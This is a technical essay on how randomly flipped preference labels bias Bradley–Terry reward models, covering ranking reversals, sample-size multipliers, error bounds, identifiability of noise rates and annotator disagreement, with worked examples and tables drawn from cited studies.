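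How often real feature differences are close enough to elliptical is an open question. According to Cramer, Ruud conceded that his own result relied on an assumption too restrictive to apply generally. Park and Weisberg fitted a straight line to a quadratic curve in a small simulation. The estimated weights pointed in nearly the right direction when the features were normal, but were off by an average of 26 degrees when the features were skewed and the true weights were 1 and −1. With the same skewed features and weights of 1 and 1, the estimates did not have this problem, because the linearity condition happened to hold. Flips change the logistic curve much less than a quadratic curve differs from a straight line, so the 26 degrees is not a forecast for reward models.

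The condition can fail in preference data with on-or-off features. Suppose that a correct answer adds 4 to the reward, each of three stylistic merits adds 1, and the two responses in every collected pair differ in only one of these features. Each weight is then fitted to its own set of comparisons, and at a flip rate of 10 percent the fitted weights are 2.05 for correctness and 0.78 for each stylistic merit. Correctness is now worth 2.6 times as much as one merit, down from 4 times. The three merits together are worth 2.33, so the model scores a wrong answer with all three above a correct answer with none, although the correct answer's true reward is higher by 1.

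### When the ranking survives

Such a reversal cannot happen if judges compare all the responses equally often and the model can give each response any reward, because the fit then depends only on how often each response wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit to uniformly sampled pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others. The theorem applies whenever the reward model's input omits something that affects the labels, such as whether a label was flipped.

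The theorem follows from the condition for a minimum. At the best fit, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as the data contain:

sum of σ(fitted gap) over all opponents = sum of q over all opponents.

If A's fitted reward is higher than B's, A has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, and so more predicted wins. The fitted rewards therefore have the same order as the recorded wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalize large rewards in their loss, which compresses the fitted rewards but does not change their order.

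Flips rescale the expected wins of all responses in the same way. If a response would win W of its n − 1 comparisons on average without flips, it wins

(n − 1)ε + (1 − 2ε)W

with them. For A, B and C with true gaps of 2, the expected wins in a round of three comparisons are 1.86, 1.00 and 0.14 without flips, and 1.69, 1.00 and 0.31 when 10 percent of labels flip. The order is unchanged at any flip rate below one half, and under the Bradley–Terry model it is the order of the true rewards.

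Even when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one player below another whom that player usually beats. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives an example with three players, in which the first narrowly beats both of the others and the second beats the third almost every time. Suppose, for example, that the narrow wins have probability 60 percent and the lopsided one 90 percent. If each pair plays once, the first player expects 1.2 wins and the second 1.3, so the fit ranks the second player higher.

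Among Bertrand and colleagues' players, the first beats the third only 60 percent of the time, while the second beats the third 90 percent of the time. Symmetric flips of Bradley–Terry labels cannot produce this pattern. Because q rises with the true gap, the best of three responses must beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity, and the players' results violate it.

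The InstructGPT procedure comes close to the favourable case within each prompt, because splitting a full ranking into all its pairs compares every response with every other exactly once. However, ranking mistakes may not act like symmetric noise. A contractor who ranks one response a place too high reverses a single close pair and doesn't change the pairs with a clear winner. The reward model also scores all prompts with one network, so it can't set each response's reward independently.

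### A chain of comparisons that reverses two responses

Suppose response A's true reward is 6 higher than D's, B's is 2.9 higher than C's, and C's is 2.9 higher than D's. B's reward is then 5.8 higher than D's, so A is the best response, 0.2 ahead of B. Judges compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, and 10 percent of the labels flip.

The fit shrinks the gap of 6 between D and A to 2.18, or 36 percent of its size, and the gaps of 2.9 between D and C and between C and B to 1.80 each, or 62 percent. With D's reward set to zero, A gets a reward of 2.18, C 1.80 and B 3.60, so B is now about 1.4 ahead of A.

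Because these comparisons form a chain with no loops, the fitted model matches every recorded probability exactly, and more labels for the same pairs would not change the result. Testing on held-out comparisons of these pairs would not expose the error, since the model orders each of them correctly. The error concerns only a pair that no judge has seen. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a fitted gap always has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true gap. That condition is not met here, since the error is about 1.6 and the true gap is 0.2.

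Direct comparisons of A with B help, but it takes quite a few of them:

| Pairs compared | Fitted lead of A over B |
|---|---|
| The three pairs in the chain | −1.43 |
| The chain and A–B, equally often | −0.03 |
| All six pairs, equally often | 0.12 |
| True lead | 0.20 |

Even when judges compare A with B as often as each pair in the chain, B stays very slightly ahead, because the labels for A and B favour A by only 54 to 46, which is not quite enough to outweigh the strong indirect evidence for B. If judges compare A with B twice as often as each pair in the chain, A moves ahead by about 0.06.

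Language model datasets rarely contain such chains between individual responses, and their pairs are linked mainly through shared features. The example of correctness and style shows the same error arising through shared features, with one large step set against several small ones.

### What a general ranking theorem requires

A theorem by Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, appears to rule out such reversals. It applies to classification-calibrated losses, including the log loss. With these losses, the best score for any single input always favours the more probable label. Nishimori and colleagues assume that most labels for each pair favour the response with the higher true reward, and that every pair has some chance of being compared. They conclude that the reward function with the lowest expected loss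 ranks all responses correctly.

Symmetric flips satisfy the first assumption because they never change which response has the majority. The chain narrowly violates the second. If judges also compare each of the three missing pairs once for every thousand comparisons of each pair in the chain, both assumptions hold, and minimizing the log loss still gives B a reward about 1.41 higher than A's.

The conflict comes from the set of functions the theorem minimizes over. Nishimori and colleagues restrict the score of a pair to a difference between two rewards and define the lowest expected loss as an infimum over reward functions. Read literally, the theorem is about reward differences, and the modified chain is a counterexample.

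The proof uses a different minimum, the lowest expected loss over all functions of a pair of responses. Such a function can score A against B without regard to how it scores A against D. The proof relies on a result from classification theory by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe that if the expected loss of a sequence of functions approaches this minimum, their error rate approaches its lowest possible value too. It then compares the fitted rewards with the Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier label for each pair separately. The argument therefore covers a reward function only if its expected loss reaches that unrestricted minimum.

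For unflipped Bradley–Terry data and the log loss, the true rewards reach the unrestricted minimum because they reproduce every preference probability. With flips, the best unrestricted score for each pair is its apparent gap L. Apparent gaps don't add up across pairs the way reward differences do, so no reward function reaches the minimum once judges compare all pairs of three or more responses with different rewards. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an ordinary reward model trained on flipped labels. Whether the ranking survives depends on which pairs judges compare and how often.

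The theorem does support the losses that Nishimori and colleagues recommend. They call a loss ℓ symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is always the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. If a label flips with probability ε, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

This is the original loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so flips do not change which of two reward functions has the lower expected loss. With the sigmoid loss, multiplying the true rewards by an ever larger number also brings the expected loss for all pairs at once as close as one likes to the unrestricted minimum. A version of the theorem that Nishimori and colleagues prove for such limits then guarantees the right order. But the sigmoid loss cannot recover the sizes of the gaps between rewards,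 even from clean labels.

Nishimori and colleagues tested several losses on 10,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward. They measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the trained network gave the larger digit the higher score. With the log loss, accuracy fell from 89.8 percent without added flips to 73.9 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent and 58.3 percent at 40 percent. With the sigmoid loss, it fell from 91.2 percent to 85.6 percent and 68.8 percent at the same flip rates.

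The failure of additivity probably explains little of this drop. The images were paired at random, so each digit was compared with the others about equally often, and even the log loss should then rank the digits correctly given enough data. Accuracy also fell by 22 points with the sigmoid loss, whose large-sample ranking does not depend on flips. A more likely cause is that the network trained on limited data for 100 passes, which made it easy to memorise flipped labels.

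## How many more comparisons noisy labels require

With 1,000 labels for a pair whose true gap is 2, and 10 percent of the labels flipped, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of about 1.42. The missing 0.58 is bias, which remains however many labels the developer collects. The fit also has sampling error, because another 1,000 labels would split slightly differently and move the fitted gap by about 0.08. Collecting more comparisons reduces this sampling error.

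A developer who knows the flip rate can remove the bias by fitting q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), but this increases the sampling error. The table gives the value each fit converges to and its approximate standard error.

| Labels for the pair | Ordinary fit | Fit that allows for 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.42 ± 0.25 | 2.00 ± 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1.42 ± 0.008 | 2.00 ± 0.015 |

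With few labels, the correction can increase the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the sampling variance. For this pair, the ordinary fit has the lower error below about 50 labels. For a pair with a true gap of 0.5, where the bias is only 0.10, it has the lower error below about 250. These thresholds are rough because they rely on large-sample formulas.

The same split arises when the labels are correct but the inputs are inaccurate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes simulations with clean Bradley–Terry labels and slightly inaccurate features, in which more comparisons reduced the statistical error but did not remove the effect of the inaccurate features. For mislabelled yes-or-no data, *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) credits Neuhaus with a 1999 study of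 the bias and the extra sampling error (loss of efficiency).

### The information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely one comparison pins down Δ. For a label that favours A with probability q, it is the squared slope of q divided by the variance of the label:

I = (dq/dΔ)² / [q(1 − q)].

With n comparisons of the same pair, the smallest standard error one can expect is about 1/√(nI), and a maximum likelihood fit with the right formula achieves it when n is large. Without flips, the slope and the variance are both σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), so I is too. Flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2ε and change the variance to

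q(1 − q) = ε(1 − ε) + (1 − 2ε)² σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)).

The first term is the variance that the flips would produce even if the judges were unanimous. Dividing the information without flips by the information with them gives the number of noisy comparisons that are worth one clean comparison:

1 + ε(1 − ε) / [(1 − 2ε)² σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

For a tie, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) is one quarter and the expression simplifies to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

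| True gap Δ | ε = 5% | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 30% | ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14 | 58 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 26 | 75 | 341 |

Random answering helps to explain the square. Suppose judges answer 20 percent of comparisons by coin toss, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 10 percent. If the developer could identify and delete the random answers, 80 percent of the comparisons would remain, each with its full information. But the random answers look like any other labels, so they stay in the dataset and dilute the rest. Near a tie, this dilution multiplies the information by another 0.8, leaving 64 percent.

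The loss is greater for large gaps because estimating them depends on how often judges prefer the worse response, which is rare. At a gap of 4, about 180 judges in 10,000 prefer it, and at a gap of 5 only 67 do. Without flips, those counts are easy to tell apart. If 10 percent of labels are flipped, the worse response gets about 1,144 labels at a gap of 4 and 1,054 at a gap of 5, and most of them are errors. At a gap of 4, the labels then carry only 11 percent of the information they would carry without flips.

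Near a tie, a temperature of 1.25 and a flip rate of 10 percent each leave 64 percent of the information. At a gap of 4, they have opposite effects. Flips reduce the information per comparison, but a known temperature of 1.25 increases it by 36 percent, because judges disagree about the lopsided pair more often and the developer can measure the gap from how often they disagree.

All these figures assume that the developer knows ε.

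### When only the order matters

Near a tie, flips barely change the sampling error of an ordinary fit, because the label's variance is close to one quarter with or without them. But flips multiply the apparent gap by 1 − 2ε, so distinguishing it from zero takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. If the true gap is 0.2, the fitted gap is two standard errors above zero after about 400 clean labels, 625 labels at a flip rate of 10 percent, or 10,000 at 40 percent. Correcting for the flips does not reduce these numbers, because for a single pair the correction increases the fitted gap and its standard error by about the same factor.

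*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a similar rule for judges who pay limited attention. Attention multiplies the reward gap by a number β, and distinguishing a gap of δ from a gap of −δ takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) labels. Near a tie, 1 − 2ε has the same effect as β. The two differ at larger gaps, because a β that is the same for every pair acts as a temperature and symmetric label noise does not.

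Xing also argues that the total attended information, rather than the number of labels, limits learning. The same applies when labels are randomly flipped. Near a tie, 1,000 labels with a flip rate of 5 percent carry as much information as about 5,000 labels with a flip rate of 30 percent. Knowing each label's flip rate also helps. If half of a dataset has each of these rates, a fit that uses both extracts about 15 percent more information than one that applies the average rate of 17.5 percent to every label.

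The large multipliers at the bottom of the table matter less for ranking two responses than for estimating the size of the reward gap between them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that an estimation error reverses a pair only if it exceeds the margin between the two rewards. At a gap of 4 and a flip rate of 10 percent, estimating the size of the gap takes nine times as many comparisons as it would without flips, but the majority of just five labels favours the better response about 99 percent of the time.

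### Error bounds for linear rewards

A reward model estimates many gaps at once. The theory is most complete for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of known features. From here on, d is the number of features, n is the total number of comparisons, and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the fitted and true gaps over the pairs in the dataset.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved that when no labels are flipped and each of d items has its own reward, the best achievable squared error from n comparisons is of order d/n. Maximum likelihood achieves this up to a constant factor. The rewards must be bounded, because otherwise the worst-case error is infinite.

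Chowdhury and colleagues extended this in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* to labels that judges randomise for privacy. Their lower bound covers every way of estimating rewards from such labels. In terms of the flip rate, it puts the squared error at no less than the order of

(d/n) · [1 + ε²/(1 − 2ε)²].

The upper bound, for an estimator with a corrected loss, puts the unsquared error at no more than the order of

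1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n).

Once the second bound is squared, the two match to within a factor of five in their dependence on ε. That is close enough at high flip rates, where both grow without limit as ε approaches one half, but much less informative at low ones. At 10 percent, the bracket in the lower bound is 1.02 and the squared factor in the upper bound is 1.56, so the two bounds alone don't establish whether flips require 2 percent more comparisons or 56 percent more. The Fisher information shows that the increase is 56 percent for close pairs and larger for the others.

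The upper bound also has a constant that grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the assumptions allow. This constant is 1/[σ(1 − σ)] evaluated at that gap, or about 57 for a gap of 4. Chowdhury and colleagues list a milder dependence as a goal for future work.

Their proof for the maximum likelihood fit, which uses q in place of σ(Δ), works only when the privacy budget is above a threshold set by the largest possible gap. This is because the loss is convex only while the fitted gaps are smaller than half the ceiling log((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 10 percent, that limit is 1.10. When a label contradicts a large fitted gap, the loss becomes nearly flat because the label is probably a flip under the model. The corrected loss, by contrast, is convex at any flip rate below one half.

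Chowdhury and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, 100 times at each sample size. They drew the features and the true weights from normal distributions and used privacy budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which correspond to flip rates of about 47.5, 37.8 and 26.9 percent. The error fell as the number of comparisons grew, and was lowest without privacy protection. They call the simulations a proof of concept and did no tuning. At the highest flip rate, each clean comparison is as informative as at least 400 noisy ones, so 10,000 noisy labels are no more informative than 25 clean ones.

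Privacy can require fewer extra comparisons if judges trust the developer with their real answers. Chowdhury and colleagues also analyse a method that adds noise once, to the training objective, and leaves the labels unchanged. The extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for flipped labels.

### The same factor for directly trained policies

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n) for language models trained directly on n comparisons. The bound assumes that the developer knows the flip rate ε and that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d features, apart from a normalising term. They conclude that noisy data require roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many samples as clean data.

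This figure compares two upper bounds, so it describes how many samples are enough to guarantee a given error. It is consistent with the larger multipliers for pairs with large gaps, because the bound for clean data is already loose. Its constant allows for the most lopsided pair permitted, and the bound with flips is less loose. For neural networks, the bound also contains a term that rises with the flip rate and does not shrink with n. That term may reflect the method of proof more than how such networks behave.

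Their general bound on the reward the policy loses includes a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) improves the rate to n^(−1/2), so halving the term takes only four times as many.

Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who can inspect the data and change a limited share of the labels. They prove that the problem is harder if the adversary acts after the privacy flips rather than before. The order would make no difference if both sources were symmetric random flips. A simple calculation suggests why it matters with an adversary. Suppose the adversary shifts the margin of preference by a. If the privacy flips come afterwards, they shrink both the true margin and the shift by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε to undo the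 flips leaves an error of a. If the adversary acts last, the flips shrink only the true margin, and the same division enlarges the error to a/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.2a for a privacy budget of 1. Collecting more comparisons does not remove either error.

### Lost information or memorised labels?

The digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues shows how much accuracy a neural network can lose to flips when the number of training pairs is fixed at 10,000. The researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model before flipping any, and never paired two images of the same digit. The table adds results for flip rates of 10 and 30 percent. Each accuracy is an average over five runs, tested on 1,000 new pairs. The second column follows from the Bradley–Terry formula if all ten digits are equally common.

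| Flip rate | Training labels that favour the larger digit | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 83% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 75% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 67% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

The standard deviation across runs was at most 1.4 points with the log loss and 3.0 with the sigmoid loss, so chance does not explain the difference between the two losses' results.

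Nishimori and colleagues do not separate how much of the drop comes from missing information and how much from memorised labels, so any split is an inference from their results. Both losses used the same labels, so information that one network extracted was available to the other. The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, did best, with 86.8 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent and 70.8 percent at 40 percent. With the log loss, the result fell 15.9 points between no flips and 20 percent flips. The ramp loss result shows that at least 12.9 of those points were recoverable from the same data. At 40 percent flips, the log loss result was down 31.5 points, of which at least 12.5 were recoverable.

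Memorisation probably explains most of the recoverable part. At every flip rate, accuracy with the log loss is within about 2.5 points of the share of training labels that favour the larger digit. A network that judged each new pair by copying the label of a similar training pair, errors included, would be expected to show this pattern. The log loss encourages such copying because its penalty keeps growing as a label contradicts the fitted gap more strongly, whereas the sigmoid loss levels off.

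It is less clear how much of the remaining drop is sampling error. A model that could already recognise the digits would have only ten rewards to learn. By a rough calculation from win rates, it could order about 97 percent of new pairs correctly after training on 10,000 labels with 40 percent flips. The network had the much harder task of also learning to recognise the digits from those labels, and even with the best loss its accuracy was far below 97 percent. Accuracy on the flipped training pairs would test memorisation more directly, because a network that had memorised them would reproduce the errors.

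The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² does not account for memorisation, which also results from limited data. The factor assumes a model with a fixed number of parameters and many more comparisons than parameters. A network that can fit every label individually may need more data than the factor implies, a different loss, or fewer training passes.

### Reward gains as the dataset grows

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with its training data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels in place of human judges. The researchers trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, for one pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the highest average gain in reward according to the large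 model.

The peak gain closely followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this line explained 99.2 percent of the variation when the labels always favoured the response with the higher reward, and 95.1 percent when the labels were noisy. A line in log M fit the noisy data about equally well, so the slowing growth is better established than the exact formula.

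Aouad and colleagues hypothesize that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear, but they did not measure how many more. Their theory gives this some support because it predicts the same form of growth with noisy labels but guarantees a gain that is smaller by an amount that depends on the noise level.

The noise in this study comes from the Bradley–Terry model, with no flips added afterwards, so its "noisy" data are the case ε = 0. Its "noiseless" data correspond to a temperature near zero. The noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6 percent of comparisons, and these differences were concentrated in close calls. A flip rate of 33.6 percent would instead affect lopsided pairs as often as close ones.

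The theoretical argument should still apply to symmetric flips, because it relies on ranking responses by their share of wins when every pair is compared, and flips preserve that order on average. If the √(log M) pattern also held, even a large loss of information might have a modest effect on the final reward. For example, if 40 percent flips were equivalent to cutting 300,000 comparisons by a factor of 25, to 12,000, √(log M) would fall by 14 percent. However, the factor of 25 applies to pairs with similar rewards. Picking the best of thousands of responses depends on the highest rewards, which are far above those of typical responses, and flips destroy more of the information when the gap is large.

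## Why one pair cannot reveal whether labels are noisy or the preference is weak

Suppose summary A wins 70 percent of a very large number of recorded comparisons with summary B. Judges may prefer A only mildly, with no flips at all, or nearly all of them may prefer A while many labels flip. Solving q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) for the judges' preference gives

σ(Δ) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

and the log-odds of this probability are the true gap:

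Δ = log[(q − ε)/(1 − q − ε)].

| Flip rate ε | Judges who prefer A | True gap Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.29 | 98% | 3.71 |
| 0.3 | 100% | Unbounded |

In every row, the expected share of labels favouring A is 70 percent, so more labels for this pair cannot show which row is correct. A million labels would estimate the win rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point but leave the flip rate as uncertain as before. Neither the flip rate nor the gap is identifiable from one pair, because the labels estimate only one probability, which depends on both.

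### The limits that one pair sets

The win rate does limit how high the flip rate can be. For flip rates below one half, (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) is a valid probability only if ε is no larger than the smaller of q and 1 − q. A 70 percent win rate allows flip rates up to 30 percent, and a 95 percent win rate allows flip rates up to only 5 percent.

Within that range, a higher flip rate always implies a larger true gap, because raising ε subtracts the same amount from the top and bottom of (q − ε)/(1 − q − ε), which moves the ratio further from 1. The gap is smallest at ε = 0, where it equals the log-odds of q, and it has no upper limit. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit assumes no flips, so its estimate is the smallest gap consistent with the labels.

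If A wins exactly half the comparisons, the reward gap is zero at every flip rate below one half, so the pair carries no information about the flip rate. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) note this in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, where they estimate a flip rate for experts who compared crystals.

### The mirror solution

Flip rates above one half give a second set of solutions. Suppose only 17 percent of judges prefer A, a gap Δ of −1.61, and 80 percent of labels flip. A then gets 3 percent of all labels from judges who prefer it and 67 percent from flipped votes for B, again totaling 70 percent. In general, replacing ε with 1 − ε and Δ with −Δ leaves q unchanged. The 70 percent pair is therefore also consistent with flip rates from 70 to 100 percent, with B as the better summary. Rates between 30 and 70 percent are impossible because they would split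 the labels more evenly than 70 to 30.

More pairs do not remove the mirror solution, because reversing every reward and changing the flip rate from ε to 1 − ε leaves every recorded probability the same. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, describe the same problem, which they call label switching, in medical data where records may misstate who has a disease. The regression coefficients change sign and the error rates swap places, but the model fits the data equally well. When they fit the model by random simulation, separate runs typically settle on different solutions, so pooling the runs can mix coefficients with their negatives.

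Their remedy is to assume that the chances of recording a sick person as sick and a healthy person as healthy add up to more than 1. Under symmetric noise both chances equal 1 − ε, so the assumption means that ε is below one half. This is usually safe for preference data, though it would fail if a script had swapped the winner and loser columns throughout. Checking a few pairs with an obvious winner would reveal that mistake.

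### One pair for every prompt

Many preference datasets contain a single pair of responses for each prompt. If the reward function is unrestricted, nothing connects the gap for one prompt to the gap for another, and each pair can absorb any flip rate that its win rate permits. Here are three prompts whose better responses win 60, 70 and 90 percent of recorded comparisons:

| Assumed flip rate | Gap, 60% wins | Gap, 70% wins | Gap, 90% wins |
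|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.96 | 2.83 |
| 9% | 0.50 | 1.07 | 4.39 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.10 | Unbounded |

All four rows fit the labels perfectly, so held-out labels for the same pairs cannot distinguish them. The most lopsided pair limits a shared flip rate to at most 10 percent here. Narrowing the rate further requires data that link the reward gaps, such as comparisons among three responses to one prompt, or another kind of evidence, such as response times or ratings of preference strength.

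With only one label per pair, even the win rates are unknown. Fitting the rewards and the flip rate ε together then gives a misleadingly definite estimate of ε = 0, whatever the true rate. This happens because an unrestricted reward function can make every reward gap arbitrarily large in the direction of the label, so each label's probability approaches 1 − ε. The likelihood of n labels then approaches (1 − ε)^n, which is highest at ε = 0.

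Okabe and colleagues faced a version of this problem. Their training set had 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, most of which had a single vote, and their network fitted these comparisons almost perfectly. Estimating the flip rate on the training comparisons would have understated it, so they used held-out comparisons and estimated 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 9.2 percent. This approach depends on the network generalizing from one pair to another, which an unrestricted reward function would not do.

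Another check of the estimator used comparisons labelled by a numerical score, with a known share of the labels reversed. A score always ranks the same pair the same way, so this check doesn't show how well the estimator can distinguish reversed labels from human judges changing their answers.

### What repeated labels add

Asking more people about the same pair doesn't help to separate label noise from a weak preference if each judgement is a fresh Bradley–Terry draw. Each label then favours A with probability q, independently of the others, so two labels disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). For the 70 percent pair, this probability is 42 percent in every row of the first table. In any larger group of labels, the distribution of the number favouring A also depends only on q.

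Repeated labels do help if each pair has one fixed true answer, which annotators report with independent errors. Two reports then disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

D = 2ε(1 − ε), so ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

If all judges share a fixed answer, a disagreement rate of 42 percent gives a flip rate of 30 percent. This is the last row of the first table, because a shared fixed answer amounts to an unbounded gap. For this pair, the choice of row follows from the assumption, and the repeated labels give no information about the win rate.

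The assumption is more useful across many pairs, since nobody needs to know the right answers. It underlies the Dawid–Skene model, which, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, began in 1979 as a way to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. In its "one-coin" version, described in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), each annotator has a single error rate. For annotators 1 and 2, the disagreement rate satisfies

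1 − 2D₁₂ = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

With three annotators there are three such equations, which are enough to find all three error rates if each rate is below one half. If annotators 1 and 2 disagree on 14 percent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 23 percent, and 2 and 3 on 26 percent, their error rates are 5, 10 and 20 percent.

If each pair has a fixed answer and all pairs share one error rate ε, then with many labels per pair, every win rate should be close to either ε or 1 − ε. Win rates of 60, 70 and 90 percent in the same dataset would refute this model. The model could fit those win rates if the error rate varied with the difficulty of the pair, but then a difficult pair with many errors would look just like a pair with a weak preference.

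### Asking the same person twice

In true-and-error models of choice, each person has a settled preference, which may differ from other people's. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) traces these models to work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971 on choices between lotteries. If a share p of people truly prefer A and everyone errs at rate ε, A wins a share p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε of the responses. This is the flip formula with p in place of σ(Δ). But when the same person answers twice, the true preference is the same both times, so the answers differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which does not depend on p.

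For the 70 percent pair, this separates the rows that disagreement between judges could not:

| Flip rate | Judges who prefer A | Two judges disagree | One judge gives two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 10% | 75% | 42% | 18% |
| 20% | 83% | 42% | 32% |
| 30% | 100% | 42% | 42% |

The last column assumes that each judge's preference stays the same on every repeat. If every judge instead makes a fresh Bradley–Terry draw each time, 42 percent of repeat labels reverse even when the labels are clean. A low reversal rate is therefore evidence that flips are rare, but a high rate could come from flips or from judges changing their preferences.

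The timing of the repeats matters too. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays constant within a block of trials but may change between blocks. This caution seems justified, since Birnbaum cites people who reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to another.

The disagreement rate D limits the flip rate ε even if judges' preferences are not fixed. If flips are independent, each report favours A with a probability between ε and 1 − ε, whatever the judge prefers. Two reports disagree least often when both judges are certain to prefer the same response, so D is at least 2ε(1 − ε). Solving D = 2ε(1 − ε) therefore gives the highest flip rate consistent with the data, which is the actual flip rate only if all judges always prefer the same response.

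In two studies, people often reversed their choices when shown the same pairs again, which either noisy labels or weak preferences could explain. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries on two occasions and reversed about 29 percent of their choices. The majority choice changed for only 4 of the pairs, but both explanations predict a stable majority. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The table below adds the InstructGPT contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Its last column assumes that every pair has the same gap.

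| Judgements compared | Disagreement | Flip rate if answers are fixed | True gap if no labels flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | 27.4% | 16% | 1.63 |
| Lottery choices, same person | 29% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Chatbot responses, same person | 32% | 20% | 1.39 |

The chatbot figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons, and the 32 percent may include repeats in which a person declared a tie. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (73.9 against 58.6 percent). Close calls would produce this difference, but chance could also explain it in a sample this small.

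### Annotator disagreement as a measure of noise

Researchers sometimes count close calls as errors. Sun and colleagues, for example, simulate imperfect annotators with Bradley–Terry randomness alone, but describe close pairs as more likely to be "mislabeled".

People also disagree for reasons that have little to do with carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually analysed disputed pairs from two datasets and found that annotators differed over the length and organisation of responses, whether a refusal was appropriate, and matters of personal taste. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to such pairs would count the minority's taste as error.

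*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Two experts judging the same item in the MultiPref dataset disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. They used a five-point scale that allowed ties, so the formula for two-way choices with fixed answers, which would imply a flip rate of one half and worthless labels, doesn't apply. The labels clearly carried information, because on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners only 9.2 percent of the time, much less often than if they had answered at random. Jha notes that datasets with several annotators' separate labels are scarce, so few allow even this much checking.

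Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference. They selected the cases for their inconsistency, so this share doesn't measure how common the problem is. A Bradley–Terry model can accurately represent a lack of preference between two responses as a tie, but someone checking annotators for reliability would probably call the answers noise.

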